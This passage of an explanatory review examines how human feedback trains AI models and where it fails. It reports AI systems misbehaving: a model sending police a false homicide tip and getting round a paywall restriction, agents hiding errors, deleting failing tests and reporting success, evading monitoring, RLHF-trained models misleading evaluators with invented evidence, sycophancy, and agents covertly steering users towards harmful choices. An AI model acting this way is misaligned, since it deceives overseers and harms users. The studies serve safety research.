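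Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that Borda count rewards lying. If the 60% claimed to prefer a refusal to the answer with a warning, the averages would become 60% for the direct answer, 50% for the refusal and 40% for the answer with a warning, so the direct answer, their favourite, would win.

Choices also don't show how much a user stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and would slightly rather read something else, so they each lose 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot mentions the grant. If the other 20% each gain 50 units, mentioning it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2. If they each gain only 2 units, the average is −0.4. Users make the same choices in both cases,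 so the reward model learns to leave the grant out in both.

No method that uses only such choices can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The standard method does recover it when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count.

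In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much this can reduce average benefit. They assumed that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so that stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, and that benefits range from 0 to 1. A parameter β sets how closely choices follow benefits. At β = 10, someone who would gain 0.1 more from one answer picks it 73% of the time. At that β, if each person makes only one comparison, for any training method there are cases where the best possible average benefit is about five times what the method achieves.

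An alternative called Nash learning achieves this limit. It treats training as a game and looks for a mix of answers that no rival mix would beat in a vote. In the medical example, it would pick the direct answer if there were no penalty for drifting from the original model. The standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large, and with the usual penalty it can get exponentially worse as β grows. Nobody has measured the actual loss in a commercial model.

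### Several explanations for the same clicks

A 50% split could arise in at least three other ways. Every rater might waver between the answers, half might always choose A and half always B, or the interface might make raters pick when they have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that these cases can't be told apart using anonymous forced choices. Each calls for a different response from the developer, who could average out the wavering, tailor answers to the two camps, or ask further questions if nobody has a preference.

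Two changes to the task would separate them. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference, and asking the same rater twice shows how much of the disagreement lasts:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two raters disagree − how often one rater contradicts herself)

If two raters disagree 50% of the time and a single rater contradicts herself 32% of the time, the lasting disagreement is 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations where the right response was known, a rule based on forced choices alone did little better than chance, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably picked it. Saravanan and colleagues didn't test real raters, who might remember their first answer and repeat it. That would make their disagreement look more lasting than it is.

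Repeat ratings can also mislead a developer who ignores context. In the risk example, suppose all raters have the same tastes and differ only in their instructions. If each person sees the same instructions both times, she contradicts herself 34% of the time on average, and the formula gives a lasting disagreement of 0.32, well above the 0.15 at which the simulated rule would tailor answers to individuals. If each person instead gets random instructions each time, the formula gives 0, and the variation looks like noise. To find the real cause, the developer would have to vary the instructions deliberately and record them.

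Even a complete record of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. A rater who always picks the longer answer might value length, or she might value something else and be biased towards longer answers.

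- She may like long answers and pick what she likes.
- She may dislike long answers and always pick what she dislikes.
- She may not care about either answer and click on the longer one out of habit.

All three accounts predict the same clicks in every situation, so observing more of her choices can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account, as scientists often do in such cases, doesn't work here. Reversing both the values and the planner barely complicates an account, and "she just does this" is simpler than any realistic description of a person's biases. The argument is partly informal, because how simple an account looks depends on the language used to write it.

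Few people would take the second account seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about how others pursue what they want. They call these normative assumptions, and they can't come from behaviour alone. One such assumption, in the Bradley–Terry model, is that people pick the better answer more often than not. The risk example needs another, because the labels are the same whether the warning told raters about a real danger or only made them nervous. The 90% figure is the better guide in the first case, and the 30% figure is in the second.

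### Assuming particular biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, broke the tie by specifying which biases a person might have. In their simulations, someone walks around a grid looking for a place to eat. She may have false beliefs, such as that a closed noodle shop is open. She may also give in to temptation, because she discounts future rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d. She would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But she would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, since these are worth $3.44 and $3.23 to her now.

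In one test, the person went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that allowed only for random error inferred that she preferred doughnuts, while a model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Her route can also be evidence. If she walks towards the café and turns into a doughnut shop on the way, she has probably given in to temptation. If she takes a long detour around the shop, she probably expected to give in if she passed it. Evans and colleagues showed these routes, along with earlier trips to the café, to 120 people, who rated temptation the most plausible explanation. This suggests that the model's normative assumptions match people's, but it doesn't establish that they are correct.

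The approach works only if the developer includes the right biases. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that when a method infers rewards from behaviour, very small errors in the assumed link between the two can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that psychology can make models of this link more accurate but never free of error.

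### Recording the context

The most direct remedy is to record the context and give it to the reward model. In the risk example, the model could then learn both gaps, 2.2 and −0.85. If the developer also assigned the instructions at random, the difference between the gaps would measure the warning's effect.

Developers often collect ratings from users who write their own prompts, which makes it harder to tell what causes their preferences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialised topics than other people do and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their ratings can't easily learn whether technical answers suit the topic or the person.

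They tested this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used a version with artificial labels for both standards on every answer. They always specified which standard each reward model should apply, but varied how often that standard matched the type of prompt in the training data. When the two always matched, as in the original data, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. A model with a separate output for each standard did better than one that took the standard as an extra input, and training it to ignore the type of prompt helped further.

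Qualities of the answers can be correlated in the same way. In another test, the correct choice depended on an answer's truthfulness and on how well it followed instructions. When these two qualities had a correlation of 0.6 in the training data, the reward model chose correctly on 67.8% of similar new examples, but on only 59.7% of examples where one quality tended to be high when the other was low. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset that the test drew on.

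Causal methods like these need data that include the context and enough unusual combinations of person, prompt and answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers usually can't observe a user's purpose, and suggest asking users for their reasons or inferring that purpose from their background and past behaviour.

### Learning a range of scores

When nobody recorded the context, a reward model can at least indicate where context seems to matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something other than the answer affected the ratings. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 77% on the harmlessness half, but 53% when they combined the halves without recording which standard the raters had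 used.

They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The cautious version in the table uses each answer's score at the first percentile, near the bottom of its range.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
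| Single score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging cautiously, because the range by itself made the model slightly worse. Caution lowers the score of anything raters disagree about, which could include information that matters greatly to a minority. The method also doesn't identify the hidden context, and can fail to detect it at all. If the two answers in the risk example were the only data, ranges with equal averages would fit the 50% split, however wide they were.

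### Modelling each rater

Another approach gives each rater a reliability parameter, also written β, which multiplies the gap between two answers' scores. Liu and colleagues explain that a rater with a high β makes choices that closely follow the shared scores. They consider a single number per person too restrictive, because the same person may be reliable on some topics and not on others. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability vary with the rater's context and allows it to be negative for someone who tends to pick the worse answer.

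These models assume that there is one correct ranking, which people follow more or less well. In the risk example, such a model could fit the data perfectly with a gap of 2.2 in favour of the cautious answer, and a β of 1 for raters who saw the warning and about −0.39 for those who didn't. It could fit equally well with a gap of 0.85 in favour of the blunt answer, and a β of 1 for raters who didn't see the warning and about −2.6 for those who did. Each version treats one group as tending to choose the worse answer, and the data don't favour either version.

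Other methods account for differences in what people want. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden group, and changes their weights according to the prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. Both depend on stable differences between people or groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't learn what hidden types of rater want from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of three or more answers.

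Personalisation may also fail to preserve variety. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can take account of diverse raters and still reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

Carefully selecting which comparisons to label may not help much when raters differ. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested methods that select the comparisons the model is most uncertain about. On artificial labels from a single consistent source, its new method usually matched or beat the alternatives. On labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods beat random selection. The researchers suspect that the crowd had several conflicting sets of preferences, which their models couldn't represent.

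### Preferences that go in circles

Pooled choices can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices can only give all three answers the same score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that a mixture of consistent rankings can explain such cycles, though it studied choices made by language models, not people.

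General preference models represent cycles directly. They predict the result of each comparison from both answers together, so an answer's strength can depend on its rival. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in one widely cited version. It can't always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, such as a safe reply that people prefer to three flawed ones. Their own model adds two parts:

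gap between A and B = (r_A − r_B) + c(A, B)

The first part is an ordinary difference in scores. The second captures cyclic preferences and changes sign when A and B are swapped. This improved results for a small language model by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

This small gain suggests that cycles aren't the main problem, at least on that benchmark. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. But a cycle among poor answers does little harm if a better answer beats them all. Allowing cycles also doesn't recover hidden context. In the risk example, a general preference model would still predict a 50% split.

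### Training that tolerates errors

Noise-robust training assumes that some labels are wrong and is designed to limit their influence. The simplest version assumes that a fixed share of labels are reversed at random, as in Wu's test, and estimates the true choices from the observed ones. An observed split of 50% stays at 50% after correction for any error rate below one half, so the correction has no effect on the risk example.

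More advanced methods rely on weaker assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe a doubly robust method that needs only one of two models to be correct, either the model of people's preferences or the model of how the original system generated its answers. Other methods are designed for the worst case within a set distance of the observed preferences. Such methods can limit the damage from a moderate error, but the developer still has to decide which preferences count as true.

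A developer can also look for mistakes in the reward model itself. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained several preference models on the same data and had language models search for pairs of answers on which the preference models disagreed. In small experiments with an artificial judge, this search found more cases where the preference models' average prediction reversed a clear preference. People could then label such cases. However, the researchers note that the preference models may agree and still be wrong. If they all learned from the pooled labels in the risk example, they would agree that the cautious and blunt answers were equally good.

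## When can human feedback identify harmful model behaviour?

Better ways of combining ratings only help with harms that raters notice. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files and reports that it has tidied them up, a rater who reads only the report may give it a high score, and so may every other rater. Feedback can identify harmful behaviour reliably when five conditions hold:

1. The rater can see the harm, or evidence of it.
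2. She can recognise it as harmful.
3. Her standard of harm is stable, and other raters share it.
4. She is still paying attention when the harm appears.
5. She judges the output after its consequences are known.

A racial insult in reply to a homework question meets all five conditions. The rater can see it, needs no expertise to recognise it, and doesn't have to wait to find out whether it does damage. Many other harms fail at least one.

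### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect how well a rater finds harm. Sensitivity is how well she can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. Her threshold is how suspicious she has to be before she flags an output. Flagging a harmful output is a hit, and flagging a harmless one is a false alarm.

Suppose a rater reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The table compares her results at two thresholds.

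| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Harmful outputs she flags | 80 | 60 |
| Harmless outputs she flags | 495 | 99 |
| Flags that are correct | 80 of 575 (14%) | 60 of 159 (38%) |
| Harmful outputs she misses | 20 | 40 |

At the looser threshold she judges 95% of the harmless outputs correctly, but most of her flags are still wrong because harmless outputs are far more common than harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, about 8 of her 508 flags would be correct, or less than 2%.

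The stricter threshold avoids 396 false alarms but misses 20 more harmful outputs. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful output is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of rude replies, but probably not of instructions for making a poison.

The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. The formula assumes that the rater's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and harmless outputs. Her d′ is about 2.5 at the looser threshold and 2.6 at the stricter one, so she distinguishes harmful from harmless outputs about equally well at both.

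The wording of her instructions could cause this change. She might use the looser threshold when told to flag anything that could hurt someone, and the stricter one when told to flag only clear violations. Fatigue could also cause it, because a tired rater who must explain every flag in writing may flag only the obvious cases. In either case, at least 416 of her verdicts change, and a developer who retested her would find her inconsistent even though her sensitivity had not changed.

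Fatigue can also reduce sensitivity. If her hit rate fell to 60% but her false alarm rate stayed at 5%, her d′ would drop to 1.9. A developer who knew only the hit rate couldn't tell whether her sensitivity had fallen or her threshold had become stricter.

Thresholds matter most when someone has to give a yes-or-no verdict, as in red-teaming and audits. A rater who compares two answers only has to decide which seems worse. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5, she would prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one about 96% of the time, if harm were all she considered. Comparisons still depend on her sensitivity, which is zero if she can't tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

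### Harm the rater cannot see

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it had seen someone matching the description, although the site gave no description of the killer.

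Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out actions such as logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of unintended action, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

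Almost anyone who saw the police page and the message together would have recognised the problem. But a rater who saw only a note that the model had completed a form would have had no reason to object, and might have given it a high score.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a model when raters see only part of what happened. In their theory, the rater forms a belief about the part she can't see and judges the model by the average result she expects. Training then favours whatever looks best to her. This can go wrong in two ways:

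- In deceptive inflation, the model gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate its results more than she otherwise would.
- In overjustification, the model makes the rater less likely to underestimate its results, but does worse work as a consequence.

They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, at least one of these must happen when the behaviour that looks best isn't really the best. The comparison is with a truly best behaviour that doesn't also look best.

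In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or failed to install it and hid the error. As an invented illustration, suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the rater values a success at 6 points, a visible failure at −4, a hidden failure at −5 and a skipped installation at 0.

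1. If the agent leaves error messages visible, the average result is worth (6 − 4)/2 = 1, and the rater judges it correctly.
2. If the agent hides them, the average result is really worth (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5, so hiding errors is worse.
3. When an attempt fails and the agent hides the error, the rater sees only that the log doesn't mention the program. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that this conceals a failure, she values it at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding errors therefore seems to be worth (6 − 0.5)/2 = 2.75.

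Training on the evaluator's ratings would teach the agent to hide errors unless she thought the chance of a concealed failure was above 80%.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which adds text the rater would rather not read. If she tends to assume that the agent skipped the installation when the log doesn't show it, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

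These failures can occur even when preferences are stable, since the theory assumes a single rater whose values never change. As with hidden context, more ratings wouldn't help. Her ratings would be right on average if she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, but real raters rarely meet both conditions.

A developer could try to correct the ratings by modelling what the rater believes about the part she can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them, and the standard method in none. The corrected method failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so it's impossible to tell from her choices how much she objects to the command itself.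 The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted the same ambiguity there.

### Harm that looks like good work

Showing raters everything doesn't help if they can't judge what they see, as with AISI's judges who can't tell from reading code whether it will run. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this problem worse, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every one of a set of tests that people had had unlimited time to write.

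The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. All the judges earned more for correct judgements, and none of them knew whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF. The table shows the results for three training rewards. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

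| What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers: a reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

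In all three cases, the models' outputs were hardly more correct after training. For the programs, approval and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they should also have accepted more correct programs, unless they were already accepting almost all of them. This suggests that training made the evaluators less able to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

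The trained models' false arguments were more convincing. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the students' tests found errors in an original model's program that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but found none in a trained model's program that passed only 26.8%.

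The students didn't make these mistakes through lack of effort. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding what looks right to people rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

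The experiment used small models and only ten students. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming task, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. This reward was a reasonable substitute, since it correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the students' own verdicts. More time or expertise might have helped the evaluators. Developers can also test code far more thoroughly than these students did, although no test can check every quality that matters in a program.

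Coding agents sometimes exaggerate their success in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases in about 2% of them. Attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. One agent that had to update a set of tests deleted a test that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. A user who read only that summary would probably have approved. The study doesn't show that human ratings taught the agents to do this.

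Tools that examine a model's internal activity may not catch such errors either. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The detector did little better than guessing on incorrect programs from the model they had trained themselves.

### When harm becomes rare

If training works, raters see fewer harmful outputs, and this can change how they judge the rest. Psychologists have found two opposing effects.

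People miss rare targets more often than common ones, as Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 with searches for objects on a screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer, and cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game that involved spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

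Some of these misses may come from answering too fast, since people in laboratory searches can often correct a mistake if they get a second chance. But when Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies, slowing people down didn't solve the problem, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that worked was adding short periods when targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. This also increased false alarms, so it may have made people more willing to report a target without making them better at telling whether one was there.

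The other effect is that people widen their idea of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purplish dots blue. This still happened when the researchers told them that blue dots would become rarer, or instructed or paid them to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed.

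The last of the seven studies most closely resembles rating AI outputs for harm. Participants played members of an ethics committee and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. After clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones than they had at the start. In a group where the mix of proposals didn't change, the rejection rate for ambiguous ones was about the same at the end as at the start.

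Whether people get feedback on their answers helps to explain which effect occurs. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they learned after each answer whether it was correct, and more willing when they got no feedback. Their sensitivity hardly changed in either case, so the shift was mainly in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

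Telling raters about their errors could affect how readily they flag outputs. Suppose the rater with 80% hits and 5% false alarms judges 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful. She misses 100 and raises 25 false alarms. When 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, she misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms. If someone corrects her each time, she learns that nearly all her errors are false alarms and has a reason to flag fewer outputs. If nobody does, she may notice only that she now flags about 6% of outputs, down from more than 40%. She might suspect that she is missing some and start to flag more.

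The psychologist Patrick Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same when people searched for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, people missed more of them if they received feedback. Without feedback, they raised more false alarms, but their miss rate didn't reliably change.

People probably don't need feedback on every answer to become stricter. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who had first done a task using rounded and bumpy shapes with feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped. Baggage screeners may similarly have learned from experience that weapons are rare, even if they seldom find out whether they were right about a particular bag.

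Raters who score one reply at a time usually don't find out whether they were right, so they seem more likely to widen their idea of harm. As a model improves, they might start to flag replies they would once have accepted. The number of flags could then fall very little, and the developer could train the model to refuse harmless requests. An auditor who searches long records of an agent's actions and expects nearly all of them to be fine seems more likely to miss a harmful one. These are predictions from experiments on dots, shapes and imaginary research proposals, and AISI still wants researchers to measure how such an imbalance between harmless and harmful actions affects human auditors.

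Raters are sometimes right to widen their idea of harm. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who can't find yellow bananas is right to start counting speckled ones as ripe, but a radiologist shouldn't start counting healthy tissue as a tumour when tumours become rare. A developer may likewise want raters to become stricter once the worst outputs have disappeared, but the number of flags is then no longer a fair measure of progress.

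Raters also need to agree on where harm begins. In the experiment with the dots, people who got no feedback drew the line between blue and purple in different places, while those who got feedback adopted the researchers' line. Feedback can likewise teach raters a shared standard of harm, but it doesn't establish that the standard is right. In Ghafouri and colleagues' panels, verdicts changed with the choice of raters. If people sincerely disagree like this about what is harmful, a hit rate only measures their agreement with whoever decided which answers were correct.

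### Consequences that appear later

Some outputs cause harm only after someone acts on them. A laptop recommendation may seem helpful until the buyer discovers that the laptop can't run the software she needs. Flattering advice, a form of sycophancy, may get a good rating when it is given and turn out badly a year later.

Raters may judge a chatbot's advice better if they learn its outcome. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues showed raters a simulated outcome of the advice, such as how a purchase turned out, before they rated it. Models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on ratings given without an outcome. The method is limited by the quality of the simulation, which might omit rare or unfamiliar harms.

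Knowing the outcome can also distort judgement. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient died, even though the surgeon had the same information either way. Raters who know the consequences can better judge whether harm occurred, but they may be too harsh on a sensible answer that turned out badly and too lenient on a reckless one that turned out well. The false police tip did little damage because it was marked as spam, but that doesn't make sending it acceptable.

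### How far to trust feedback on different harms

No experiment has compared all these kinds of harm, so the ratings in the last column are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Kind of harm | Condition most at risk | How far to trust ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| An insult or threat in a short reply | None, though standards may widen as such replies become rare | High |
| A borderline request, such as violent fiction | A stable, shared standard | Low as a yes-or-no verdict, but useful for learning who objects |
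| An error that takes expertise to notice | Recognition | Low for a hurried rater, higher for an expert with time to check |
| A false argument from a model trained to win approval | Recognition, which training can make harder | Low, and possibly lower after more training |
| An action outside the rater's view, such as the police tip | Visibility | Very low from a summary, much higher if the rater sees the action itself |
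| A rare harmful step in a long record of an agent's work | Attention | Low, even if the step is easy to recognise |
| Advice that does damage months later | Knowledge of the consequences | Low at first, higher once the outcome is known |

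## What happens when an AI shapes the preferences it is judged by?

Ratings are harder to interpret when the AI has influenced the person who gives them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to shout at her sister. The chatbot could earn a good rating by telling her what she hopes to hear, that she was right. That rating would reflect a preference she already had, though perhaps not one that serves her well. The chatbot could also earn a good rating by changing what she wants. Over several weeks, it might persuade her that family matters less than she thought, until she prefers its company to her sister's. She would then be judging the chatbot by a preference it helped create.

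### Pleasing people as they are

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault. On average, eleven leading models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the act.

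The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the posters and read a single reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to be either affirming or critical. The table shows how average ratings after affirming replies differed from those after critical ones.

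| Participants' ratings | Imagined conflicts (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply | 9% and 15% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to return to it. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its affirmation influenced their judgement just as much.

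The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers had only the participants' accounts of the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, since the forum had judged those posters to be in the wrong.

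*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It examined them for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange would distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect people rating some more generously than others.

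However, each rating covered a whole conversation, so users may have liked something else about it, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The comparison suggests only that a high rating is not good evidence that a conversation was safe. PRISM-X supports the same conclusion, since it found that people rated more sycophantic replies higher.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

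The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

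honest reply: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

flattering reply: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

At w = 0.2, the honest reply wins 7.2 to 6.6. At w = 0.4, the flattering reply wins 7.2 to 6.4. The order changes at about w = 0.29, although the underlying scores for each reply stay the same.

User feedback also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to showing that this feedback had rewarded the wrong thing.

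OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company called its own explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if users came to regret following flattering advice, but less if the advice changed them so that they remained satisfied.

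### Changing what people choose

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI with a hidden aim could change people's choices. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents. The first tried to help the user, the second had secret instructions to steer the user towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim as the second plus a list of psychological tactics. Each participant faced three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the agent.

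| Emotional situations | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

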